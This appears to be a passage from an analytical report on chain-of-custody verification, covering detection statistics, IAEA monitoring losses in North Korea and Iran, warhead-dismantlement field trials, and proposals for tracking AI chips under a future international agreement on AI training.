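So far, every check has been perfect. Suppose instead that a check recognises an opened container with probability $p$. An opened container then goes unnoticed with probability $1-pn/N$, and the approximation becomes:

$$n = \frac{N\left(1-b^{1/D}\right)}{p}$$

If each check has a 90% chance of detecting an opened container, finding at least one of four opened containers takes about 117 checks instead of 105. For a single opened container, the formula gives 211 checks, more than the 200 containers in the store. Even if inspectors examine every container, they have only a 90% chance of finding it.

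If a check detects only 50% of openings, inspectors can't reach a 95% chance of finding at least one of four opened containers, because checking the whole store would still miss all four about 6% of the time. They need a better check, or an additional one that fails for different reasons, because more checks of the same kind won't help. Two independent methods that each detect 90% of openings would together detect 99%, and 192 checks would then give a 95% chance of finding a single opened container.

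The value of $p$ has to be estimated from evidence. In civil safeguards, specialists have long experience of how large each instrument's errors are. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* describes a model, built by specialists from the IAEA and American institutions, that uses realistic measurement errors to estimate the detection probabilities inspections achieve. Seals on warheads have no such record. The Los Alamos attacks suggest that $p$ could be close to zero when an inspector looks only briefly at a seal that a practised attacker has opened, in which case a sample of any size would be worthless.

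### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a host has 1,000 sealed containers and has opened one. The inspectors' test detects 90% of opened seals, and it wrongly raises an alarm for 1% of untouched ones. On average, a check of every seal produces:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Opened seal (1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Untouched seals (999) | 9.99 | 989.01 |

The chance that any given alarm reflects a real opening is therefore:

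$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+9.99}\approx 8\%$$

About 11 in 12 alarms are false, even though the test is right 99% of the time. Only one seal has been opened, and there are so many untouched seals that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. An honest host would also produce about ten alarms per round, so inspectors who treated each alarm as a violation could destroy the treaty on their first visit.

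According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an IAEA advisory group treated four safeguards terms as needing a number: the quantity of material that matters, the time allowed for detection, the risk of detection and the chance of a false alarm.

The 8% figure assumes that the host has opened one seal. If it had opened ten, 48% of alarms would be real, and if it had opened 100, 91% would be. Nobody knows the true number, so an inspector who trusts the host and one who doesn't can reasonably disagree about the same broken seal. It would help if the treaty specified what happens after an alarm, such as a second test within a fixed number of days, so that the response doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the host.

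The total number of alarms is also evidence. An honest host should produce about ten, give or take three, and would produce 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time if false alarms are independent. A total of 20 would suggest that something was wrong, though the cause might be a bad batch of seals. A single opened seal would change the total too little to notice.

A second test helps far more. If the seals that fail the first test go through an independent test with the same error rates, an average of 0.81 real openings and 0.1 false alarms remain, so about 89% of the seals that fail both tests were really opened. Inspectors can use a cheap test on all 1,000 seals and send only the 11 or so that fail it to the laboratory. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent, and rough handling might make an unopened seal fail both.

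A dishonest host could also handle hundreds of seals roughly, so that false alarms become routine and inspectors stop following them up. Counting false alarms by building and work crew would make this easier to notice.

### Telling damage from tampering

Once a seal has failed, inspectors need evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than the other. A crack in the body is of little use, because a clumsy forklift driver and a man with a screwdriver can both leave one. The effect of any piece of evidence on the odds is:

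$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if someone tampered})}{P(\text{evidence if it was an accident})}$$

In the example above, the odds of tampering after one alarm are 0.9 to 9.99, or about 1 to 11. Suppose the laboratory then finds glue in the crack, and glue is 100 times more likely after tampering than after an accident. The odds become about 9 to 1 in favour of tampering, a probability of 90%. The figure of 100 is illustrative, and a laboratory could only estimate the real one by examining many seals with a known history.

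Signs that someone repaired a broken seal are probably the best evidence of deliberate tampering, since an accident alone would not leave them. They are not proof, because a technician who broke the seal by mistake might repair it to avoid trouble. It also matters whether the host reported the damage before the inspectors found it, and whether it kept the pieces.

The pattern of damage across the store also helps inspectors tell tampering from ordinary wear. If every seal along one damp wall is corroded, the damp is the most likely cause. A single broken seal on the container nearest the door, in the same week that the camera failed, is harder to attribute to wear. Inspectors could hang spare seals on empty containers in the same bunker and compare a suspect seal with them.

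They can then check evidence that doesn't involve the seal. If the camera shows the forklift hitting the container, and the bunker's other sensors recorded no movement before or after, an accident becomes much more plausible. A scan of the walls or a new radiation measurement can also help, though the warhead would still be there if the host had opened the container only to look inside or to practise.

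Monitoring records are sometimes lost along with the equipment. In June 2021, apparent sabotage hit a workshop at Karaj in Iran that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran blamed Israel. One of the four IAEA cameras there was wrecked, Iran removed all four, and the footage from the wrecked one went missing, according to Israel National News. An attack that destroys a camera may well destroy its memory too. But it would also give good cover to someone who wanted to get rid of the footage, and the broken camera would look much the same in both cases.

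### Repairing a broken record

When custody fails, the most direct remedy is to measure the item again. If the container still holds an intact warhead, inspectors can compare its radiation with the template for its type. A match does not show that the warhead is the original, but the host gains little by swapping in another real warhead, since it still gives one up.

Inspectors may not need a new measurement if another layer of containment held, such as the sealed door of the bunker. They can then reasonably fit a new seal to the container and continue.

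Other records can fill some gaps. If the signal from a truck drops out for 40 minutes, gate logs at both ends might show that the truck had no time to stop at a building where someone could have opened the container. The host keeps most of these logs, so inspectors need something to compare them with, such as a satellite image or notes from their own observer at the gate.

If none of this works, the inspectors have to accept a lasting uncertainty and record how large it is. A gap that affected one container puts at most one warhead in doubt, but if somebody had access to the archive of reference images for an hour, every seal in the store may be in doubt.

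All these remedies are much less effective after disassembly. Suppose inspectors replace a container's seal in March and send the old one to a laboratory, which reports in June that the old seal was counterfeit. Inspectors can still measure the warhead if it is in its container, but if technicians dismantled it in April, only the parts are left, and measuring the plutonium core cannot rule out that it is a spare of the same design.

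Inspectors could avoid much of this problem by changing the seal when the warhead reaches the staging area and keeping the warhead there until the laboratory has cleared the old seal. The host would need more storage space and might object to the delay. A seal that inspectors can verify on the spot would shorten the wait.

### North Korea in 2002

IAEA inspectors have faced long breaks in custody in North Korea and Iran. Neither case involved warheads, and both states ended much of the monitoring openly, whereas a state cheating on a treaty would try to leave no trace. Hibbs (2024) also notes a difference in aims in *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*: safeguards inspectors account for nuclear material in peaceful use and look for undeclared material, while disarmament inspectors might concentrate on whether a state was rebuilding its ability to make weapons. Still, the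 agency's documents describe what it lost in each case and what it thought it could recover.

From 1994, the IAEA kept inspectors at North Korea's Yongbyon site to monitor an agreed freeze on a reactor, a fuel plant and a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. On 12 December 2002, North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras and said it might act on its own if the agency did not. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor on 21 December. The next day they cut every seal at the pond holding more than 8,000 used fuel rods and disabled the cameras there. By 24 December, they had done the same at the reprocessing plant.

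According to the IAEA, inspectors watched the staff remove the seals and turn the cameras to the wall, and they took home the cut seals and the recordings from 15 cameras. Because they saw this happen, nobody had to work out whether the alarms were real. The recordings preserved the site's history up to the moment the cameras stopped.

The agency lost the ability to verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material. Its knowledge had been incomplete even before then, because it had never been able to confirm that the country's first declaration, in 1992, was complete. Although good seals could keep the known rods in the pond for a decade, they could not reveal material that North Korea had never declared.

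In late December 2002, much of the loss still looked recoverable. The IAEA wanted to put back the seals and cameras and measure the material, and inspectors could have counted the rods because they were still in the pond. *Getting Back to Go*, a 2003 essay by Wolfsthal, discussed news that American satellites had spotted trucks moving fuel rods at the site. This alarm also had more than one possible explanation, since the trucks could have been taking used fuel to the reprocessing plant, bringing new fuel to the reactor, or both.

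Reprocessing a fuel rod is roughly like disassembling a warhead, because inspectors can no longer count the original item. Once the plant dissolves the rod, they have to estimate the plutonium from waste and operating records.

Inspectors returned in July 2007, confirmed that five facilities had shut down, and then applied new seals, according to the IAEA. This gave them a new starting point but couldn't show what had happened during the four and a half years they were away. According to a resolution of the IAEA's member states, North Korea told the inspectors in April 2009 to leave and remove their equipment, and later announced that it would reprocess used fuel and turn the plutonium into weapons.

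### Iran from 2021 to 2026

Monitoring in Iran broke down in stages. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA monitored more than ordinary safeguards require, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the deal but let the IAEA's extra cameras keep running, with their data kept under seal in Iran. According to the IAEA (2022), this was meant to let inspectors recover the missing knowledge if Iran returned to the deal.

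This was a sensible way to limit the damage, because a recording that inspectors cannot watch yet is much better than no recording. But in June 2022, at Iran's request, the agency removed 27 cameras and two other monitoring devices. About forty other cameras stayed on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

That September, the IAEA said in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that recovery would require Iran to hand over all its records. Inspectors would have to check them for consistency, apply extra safeguards measures and establish whether the stored data were complete and accurate. Even if all that went well, the agency expected considerable difficulty in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had.

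In its next report, from November 2022, the IAEA said that it could eventually establish a new baseline, but that the baseline would be uncertain, and more so the longer the gap lasted. It would also be unable to rule out that Iran had worked at a very different rate during the gap. In its September 2025 report, the agency treated continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate as impossible to restore.

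The IAEA separately lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, though it has a better chance of recovering this knowledge. Inspectors were still visiting Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked them. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts Iran's stock on the day of the first attack at 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. That included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, fairly close to weapons grade, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. The agency can no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of the stock.

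A stock of uranium still exists somewhere, unlike the lost years of centrifuge production, and inspectors can weigh it if they find it. Uranium at a given enrichment is interchangeable, so they don't have to prove that each cylinder is the original, as they would with a warhead.

Even if inspectors found the uranium, they might not be able to tell whether Iran had diverted some of it. If they found 400 kilograms, they would have to decide whether the other 41 were under rubble or in a hidden store. If they found all 440.9 kilograms, they might still wonder whether Iran had replaced some of it with newly enriched uranium. Ruling that out would require knowing how many centrifuges Iran has, and the agency says it cannot restore that knowledge.

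Some of the evidence since then has been ambiguous. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The vehicles might have been there for repairs or to move the uranium. Inspectors asked to go in and count the material, and Iran replied that the site had come under illegal military attack. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month.

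Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in early June 2026, but Iran gave them no access to any nuclear facility in the reporting period that followed, according to the UK government (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the IAEA's concern in November about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. Iran said that month that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

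## Trials of complete custody systems

North Korea and Iran ended monitoring openly, so neither case shows how inspectors would fare against a host that cheated while leaving the seals on and the cameras running. The closest evidence comes from field trials in which teams playing hosts and inspectors used searches, seals, escorts and records together. Most of these trials tested whether people could carry out the procedure at all, but in the oldest, from 1967, the hosts also cheated on purpose.

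### Fake bombs in 1967

From 21 June to 20 October 1967, the United States ran Field Test 34 (FT-34) at four of its weapons plants. It had proposed that both superpowers destroy weapons and transfer the uranium to civil use, and officials wanted to know what it would take to convince Soviet inspectors and what secrets those inspectors would learn. The test used 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes, mixed in four identical batches. The inspectors were American military officers in teams of two or four.

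The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's declassified final report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), describes a simple chain of custody. Inspectors toured the rooms before and after each batch, looking for hidden nuclear material. They examined the weapons, recorded their weights and stayed outside while technicians took them apart. They then followed the plutonium to a plant in Colorado, the uranium to Tennessee and most of the other parts to Kentucky. Their equipment included cameras, rulers and Geiger counters but no seals, so they relied mainly on the weights to match a batch of weapons to its parts.

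The weights did not balance. The largest discrepancy was 800 pounds, about 3% of a batch. This equaled 93% of the weight of the fissile material that came out of a batch, so an error that size could have hidden the loss of nearly all of that material.

The other three teams that weighed the same batch came within 12 pounds of a perfect balance, so the 800 pounds was probably one team's bookkeeping error. For the last two batches, every team recorded 250 to 480 pounds more coming out than going in, which suggests a problem with the scales or the plants' own records. The agency found that the scales were unreliable, some bombs were too large for them, and inspectors made mistakes when converting kilograms to pounds. An unknown weight of metal also went up the smelter's chimney, so even the near-perfect balances must have been partly luck. The agency recommended weighing the fissile material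 separately on sensitive scales.

The fake weapons were the first form of planned cheating. Each contained some nuclear material, which the inspectors would then count as coming from a destroyed weapon. The designs ranged from a practice bomb with plutonium in its nose to a converted anti-aircraft warhead that the planners expected to pass every check. Teams judged the weapons at four levels of access:

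| What inspectors could use | Fakes they called fake | Real weapons they called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Outside view, size and weight | 3% | 15% |
| Also open access doors and Geiger counters | 40% | 10% |
| Also photographs, neutron and gamma detectors | 53% | 8% |
| Also X-ray pictures | 62% | 5% |

At the lowest level, inspectors called real weapons fake five times as often as they correctly identified fakes, so their accusations were misleading. Most of the improvement came from the access doors and Geiger counters, and even with X-rays the inspectors accepted 38% of the fakes as real. Perfect custody after inspection would only have ensured that those same fakes reached dismantlement.

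More access also exposed more secrets. Inspectors saw 34 classified items at the lowest level of access and 112 at the highest, although the plants made no attempt to hide them. Some came from empty shipping containers, which were unclassified but which inspectors used to work out the dimensions of the plutonium cores. A host could therefore have good reason to refuse an inspection of an empty container, even though custody would often require it.

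The other planned cheating took place in the laboratories that analysed the recovered uranium and plutonium. In one part of the test, the inspectors kept custody of the uranium samples, but the plant controlled the instruments. Across the whole test, plant staff interfered with 187 of 504 sample operations, for instance by adjusting an instrument remotely or substituting a chemical while the inspectors watched. The inspectors detected seven of these. In one case, a technician mentioned in front of them that part of an instrument had been changed the previous night.

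The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still regarded this 4% detection rate as a substantial risk for a host that cheated. If each attempt carried the same independent risk, a host that cheated 18 times would have about a 50% chance of getting caught. But most of the detections came from faulty equipment or careless staff, and the host got better as the test went on. Three professional scientists who repeated the work at the end missed all 12 attempts. Twelve attempts are too few to show that the risk had fallen, because a team with a 4% detection rate would miss all 12 about 63% of the time.

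FT-34 also did not test the most important attack on custody, swapping a core inside the cell. According to the breakdown by Cliff and colleagues, the hosts attempted no evasion during the room tours. Nobody hid a spare core in a wall before disassembly or kept a real one there afterwards, so the test gives no detection rate for such a swap.

### Britain and Norway change places

The UK–Norway exercises added seals, escorts and foreign inspectors. In June 2009, at a mock weapons plant in Norway, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state of "Torland" and a British team played the inspectors. Reversing the real roles helped keep British weapon secrets out of the exercise. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium core of a bomb. Over several days, the hosts pretended to dismantle the bomb in stages, using a different sealed container at each stage and a secured store overnight.

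The hosts controlled almost everything the inspectors carried, according to *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010). Inspectors handed over their phones and watches, wrote in numbered notepads that the hosts later checked, and supervised while host staff attached seals supplied by the hosts. To prevent a swap, the inspectors added their own glitter in clear adhesive to each seal shortly before use. Back in their office, they switched between old and new photographs on a screen to look for changes in the glitter pattern.

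The comparison worked very well, but applying the seals was harder. Some peeled off the painted walls, and others were in spots too awkward to photograph well. The vehicles were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction. The hosts had also covered some secret tools. The inspectors could not seal these because technicians needed them for the work, so a cover could have hidden a shielded container. The hosts had too few escorts as well, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered them and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

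The inspectors nevertheless reported high confidence that custody had remained unbroken. Four radiation checks during the process gave some support for this by confirming that the declared material was still in its container. If a seal had failed, the inspectors would have needed to account only for the time since the last check. But the cameras and the equipment checks were largely simulated, and no measurement could establish that the object had been the declared bomb in the first place.

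The UK-Norway Initiative acknowledges that the host had several opportunities to divert material. It argues that a host would be unlikely to risk using them, because the host could not have predicted them and they were unlikely to recur. This seems too generous to the host, since a state that owns the building, assigns the escorts and can rehearse beforehand could create some of these opportunities itself.

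The next exercise took place in December 2010 in a low-security building at one of AWE's sites in Britain. Britain was now the host and Norway the inspector. The planners told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests instead of volunteering help. The inspectors only had to visit a storage building, examine one container and try out a seal, to prepare for later monitoring.

The hosts refused to provide maps or explain how the container was built. They allowed four inspectors in at a time, for at most 75 minutes, citing explosive and radiation safety. They also had a security motive, because small groups on short visits are easier to control, and inspectors would find it hard to tell which reason mattered more. The sides had not agreed on what "the facility" meant. The inspectors thought it was the room with the container, but the hosts included the changing area, so putting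 on protective clothing used up much of the inspection time.

The seals went through a version of the "choose or keep" procedure. The inspectors picked two sets at random and took one away to pull apart. The other went into a clear plastic bag, which a host carried while the inspectors watched. *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2012) reports that both sides lost sight of the seals at points on the way to the container. A dishonest host could have switched them then, which would have made the random choice worthless. An inspector was allowed to check the seal once it was on the container, but the host could already have switched it by then.

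The Norwegians completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results, and they could not identify the routes a host might use to remove material. The UK-Norway Initiative concludes that a cooperative host can raise confidence. This is plausible, although the two exercises also differed in their teams, buildings and tasks. More importantly, a host that intends to cheat also has a strong reason to cooperate. The inspectors' low confidence in 2010 seems easier to justify than inspectors' high confidence in 2009.

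### LETTERPRESS and NuDiVe

In 2017, the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden held a larger exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons base, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). Participants role-played a field inspection of harmless objects that stood in for treaty items. Smartt's *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* describes custody equipment that the organisers could make available. Because a list of options doesn't show how the equipment performed, LETTERPRESS adds less to the custody record than the exercises before and after it.

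The two French–German NuDiVe exercises, held at Jülich, concentrated on the dismantlement room. The first, in September 2019, focused on procedures. About 30 experts from 13 countries took part, using a substitute radioactive source, according to the Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 exercise*. Evaluators criticised how long the adhesive seals took and recommended more flexibility in following the steps.

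Experts from 11 countries met for the second exercise in April 2022, and the organisers allowed more flexibility this time. As in 2019, the source imitated roughly 50 grams of plutonium, and the scenario assumed that technicians had already removed the explosive. The new scenario also assumed that the portal monitor, cameras and some of the seals were still in place from an earlier inspection. This saved time but meant that the teams did not practise installing the whole system.

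NuDiVe's documentation describes a careful method for protecting the inspectors' records. A host calculated a hash of each set of photographs and video while an inspector watched, and the inspectors passed the hash to their office by voice. When the files arrived, the office could recalculate the hash to check that nobody had altered them. At another point, however, the inspectors asked a host to copy data onto a storage device they had brought, and the host plugged it in. Nobody had authenticated the device, so it could have compromised the software on the terminal that handled the data.

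The inspection failed when the teams took the unsealed container of nuclear material into an unsearched room. The procedure had called for sealing that container first, where it stood, but both teams agreed to handle the others before it. The inspectors present then accepted the move without consulting their leader. The cameras should have compensated for this mistake, but one of the two in the equipment room temporarily failed. The terminal for the electronic seal also broke down, and technical staff brought in a replacement that nobody had declared authenticated.

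The inspectors reported that two of them were watching when the camera failed. The team still refused to rely on their word, because the hosts might have distracted, coerced or bribed them. A radiation template could not make up for the gap in monitoring either, because the team recorded the new template only after the container had left the equipment room and so had no earlier reading of the separated material for comparison.

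The hosts accepted part of the blame and wanted a treaty commission to review the incident. The evaluators thought better camera coverage might have preserved the inspectors' confidence. They also criticised leaving some tasks to a single inspector, and found that two of the exercise's documents gave different limits on how many people could be present. The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand, and many participants did not know the full procedure. In 2019 the evaluators had recommended more flexibility, but now they wanted teams to follow the procedures strictly. Both recommendations make sense if negotiators decide in advance which steps inspectors may change and which ones custody depends on.

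In June 2022, more than 50 participants in Brussels worked through warhead transport and storage in a tabletop exercise, according to NTI. In March 2023, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran an experiment at Menzingen in Switzerland on verifying that a site held no nuclear weapons (UNIDIR, 2023). Its partners obtained four satellite images, two optical and two radar, to test whether such images could be used to monitor a lockdown of the site. Images from a few moments in a day could reveal a long-lasting change, but a truck could leave unseen between them.

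### Testing procedures and testing cheats

These exercises look like successive attempts at the same test, but their designs answer different questions.

| Trial | Object | Deliberate cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-34, 1967 | 40 real weapons and 32 fakes | Fake weapons and altered laboratory results | Inspectors missed many fakes and most laboratory tricks |
| UK–Norway, 2009 | Cobalt source | None reported | High confidence |
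| UK–Norway, 2010 | One storage container | None reported | Low confidence |
| NuDiVe, 2022 | Source imitating 50 g of plutonium | None reported | Inspectors could not confirm dismantlement |

The UK–Norway and NuDiVe exercises and the 1999 Los Alamos demonstrations tested whether people could carry out the procedure. The three-case equipment study compared designs for a hypothetical dismantlement. Failures in such work are useful evidence, because a seal that peels off the wall when the host is honest will also peel off under a treaty. Successes are much weaker evidence about cheating, because inspectors who find nothing wrong when nobody has cheated have not shown that they could detect a diversion.

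NuDiVe 2022 shows that inspectors may refuse to approve a dismantlement even when the host appears to have been honest. In its scenario, the host had to cut its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. If honest mistakes broke custody in 2% of those dismantlements, ten warheads would be in dispute. Dismantlement could also be too slow. The exercise needed roughly three working days per warhead, and at that rate dismantling 500 in one room would take about six years. Practice should shorten this. One group in FT-34 cut its average inspection time per weapon from 26 minutes in the first batch to 16 in the second.

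FT-34 is better evidence on cheating, because its hosts used fakes and the organisers knew the right answers. It shows that certain tricks fooled the inspectors who took part. Its results cannot be used to estimate a general detection rate, since a modern host would choose different tricks and modern inspectors would have better equipment.

In a stronger trial, the organisers would secretly tell the hosts to divert material in some runs and behave honestly in others. The organisers could then count both missed diversions and false accusations. They would need many runs, because even if inspectors caught all of ten independent diversions, the organisers could be 95% confident only that the true detection rate was above about 74%. FT-34 took 43 person-years, so repeating a full exercise dozens of times is probably unrealistic. Rehearsing just the moments when custody was weakest, such as carrying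 a bag of seals to a container or moving a container before sealing it, would take much less work. Teams could do that many times in a week, with some of the hosts told to cheat, and would not need nuclear material.

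## Tracking AI chips after a first check

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Suppose two states agree to limit the size of training runs, and in January inspectors confirm that a data centre contains the 100,000 chips its owner declared. In March the owner trucks 5,000 of them to an undeclared building and starts a secret training run there. The January count was correct but, like a radiation reading from a warhead, it can't show what happened afterwards.

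*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors locate the chips at one point in time, then make sure they stay under observation. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because one training run can increasingly be spread across separate buildings. No international agreement of this kind exists. Companies and governments now track chips to support American export controls, which aim to keep the most advanced chips out of China and require weaker evidence than a treaty would.

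### Chip, server or building

A data-centre server usually holds several AI chips, often eight, mounted on circuit boards, and the servers sit in racks. Negotiators could choose as the accountable item the chip, the board, the server or the whole building.

Inspectors need to track the chips, but each chip sits under a heat sink in a closed case, so they can't look at it without stopping the server. A board is hardly easier to reach. A seal on each server covers eight chips, so inspectors would track 12,500 servers instead of 100,000 chips, though someone has to break the seal whenever a part fails. A building is easy to film, but it is hard to stop chips from leaving unnoticed, because an AI chip fits in a rucksack and gives off no radiation that a portal monitor could detect at the door. Scher and Thiergart expect missing chips to be hard to find because, from a distance, they look like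 any other computer. The nested boundaries that US and UK planners drew around warheads would probably suit chips too, with an identity in each chip, a seal on each server and cameras at the doors.

### One chip from factory to shredder

Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a regime that would follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Nobody runs such a system yet. The records and checks might look like this:

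| Handover | Record | Physical check |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication to packaging | Wafer number, position of each chip on the wafer, test result | Count the wafers and the rejected chips |
| Packaging to server maker | Serial number and cryptographic key of each finished chip | Compare the number of chips with deliveries of memory |
| Server maker to buyer | Chips in each server, buyer, destination, export licence | Seal the server and check the seal on arrival |
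| Delivery to installation | Rack position and entry in a register | Test each chip's key, photograph the seal |
| Data centre to repair shop and back | Fault, dates, old and new serial numbers | Watch the server being opened, identify the part that comes out |
| Data centre to destruction | Final entry in the register | Identify the chip, then watch the shredding |

The first handover is hard to check because a plant can hide working chips by reporting them as failed. Plants print many chips on each silicon wafer, and some always fail. Suppose a plant makes a million chips a year and 30% fail. If it reports 32%, it can keep 20,000 working chips off the register. Inspectors could count the scrap, and they could also compare the plant's reported output with the supply of high-bandwidth memory. AI chips need this memory, and only three companies make it, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.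 If each chip takes eight stacks of memory, the 20,000 hidden chips would need 160,000 stacks that the reported output doesn't account for.

Repair would probably cause the most trouble in practice. A dead chip can't be identified electronically, so its label may be the only evidence of which chip it is. An owner could buy a dead chip as scrap, give it the serial number of a working one and send it off as a routine failure, then move the working chip elsewhere. The owner could do the same when sending chips to be shredded. To prevent this, inspectors need a way to identify the chip's package that still works after the electronics fail, such as checking its surface texture against a record made at the factory.

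### How a chip can identify itself

Serial numbers are as easy to forge on chips as on containers, so inspectors would do better to rely on a private key, a secret number that the manufacturer puts in each chip. The manufacturer also records a matching public key. Inspectors send the chip a random message, the chip signs it with the private key, and the inspectors check the signature against the public key. Such a signed statement from hardware about its identity or software is called an attestation.

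The signature shows only that something holding the key has just replied. If a laboratory extracts the key, any computer can reply in the chip's place. A host that extracted 1,000 keys could use one cheap computer to answer for 1,000 chips that had left months earlier. According to Scher and Thiergart, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains such a key. In 2024 they judged, though they were unsure, that existing chips were probably not secure against the most capable states, mainly because the chips had apparently not been tested very rigorously.

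A physical unclonable function can make the key harder to steal, because the chip regenerates the key each time it starts and never stores a copy. But the key still has to exist while the chip runs, and a state that controls the chip's design or the factory might build in a way to read it.

### How inspectors could locate it

The usual proposal for checking a chip's location remotely is to have a trusted server time the chip's signed reply. The delay shows the maximum distance the chip could be from the server. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

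Locating a chip to within 20 miles is often good enough for export controls, where the question is whether a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China. It is much less useful for a treaty between the United States and China, because chips could be in an undeclared cluster in the next industrial estate without ever leaving the country. A trusted timing device inside the declared data centre could set a tighter limit on how far away a chip is, but inspectors would then have to protect that device from the host.

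Timing also locates the key, which may no longer be in the chip. The cheap machine with 1,000 stolen keys would pass every location check if the host kept it in the declared building. Even a correct location does not show who is using the chip over the internet or which model it runs.

### Sealed servers and cameras

Scher and Thiergart's low-technology approach avoids most of these problems by relying on human inspectors. States declare their data centres and keep a register of chips, inspectors check a random sample, and cameras and perimeter controls monitor the sites between visits. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today but politically difficult, because it lets foreigners into data centres that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. Concentrating the chips in fewer data centres would make inspection and monitoring easier. Of the eight proposed agreements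 that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only one would move the chips into monitored facilities.

Someone could fake camera footage with synthetic video, as in a weapons plant. A person carrying a chip out in a bag of tools is also harder to spot than a forklift carrying a warhead.

A tamper-indicating enclosure around each server would make that theft harder. The safety objections to electronic seals on warheads mostly don't apply to servers, which have no high explosive nearby and already have power. The radio-echo sensor that detected a needle entering a desktop computer is about the right size. But a server needs a lot of cooling, and every vent is a possible way in. It also has cables running in and out, and it breaks down much more often than a stored warhead needs attention, with each repair requiring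 someone to open the enclosure.

One proposed design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee or FlexHEG, puts a small secure processor beside the AI chip and encloses both. If the enclosure detects tampering, it might destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version for chips already in use would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. A year later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed suitable server enclosures among the things that needed to be designed and manufactured.

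Self-destruction makes false alarms very expensive. If 1% of 12,500 enclosures raised a false alarm in a year, the owner would lose 125 servers, or 1,000 chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the standard should be hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as in IAEA inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. That seems right for custody, provided inspectors come soon enough. If they find a broken seal only after six months, the chips may already have finished a secret training run.

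### What is in use and what is still a proposal

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers and export paperwork | In use |
| Visits by the vendor after delivery | In use by Nvidia |
| Nvidia's location software | In use on more than 100,000 chips |
| Keys and attestation | In some chips; doubtful against a determined state |
| Legal duty to track exported chips | In a US bill, not yet law |
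| International register of chips | Proposal; possible within a year, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
| Treaty inspections and cameras | Proposal; existing equipment could support them |
| Tamper-indicating server enclosures | Proposal; needs design, manufacture and testing |

Nvidia, the American company at the centre of the smuggling cases, made its Fleet Intelligence software generally available in May 2026, free of charge (Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use the software. The data would support audits by the US Commerce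 Department's export-control bureau.

Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date and no list of covered chips. Attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so many older chips can't provide the strongest evidence. The software covers only about half a percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

A smuggler is unlikely to install the software at all, so the useful warning is a missing report, as when a weapons bunker stops sending its "All OK" signal. But this works only if someone knows which chips should be reporting and checks on any that aren't. If customers may switch the software off for ordinary reasons, a missing report is much weaker evidence of smuggling.

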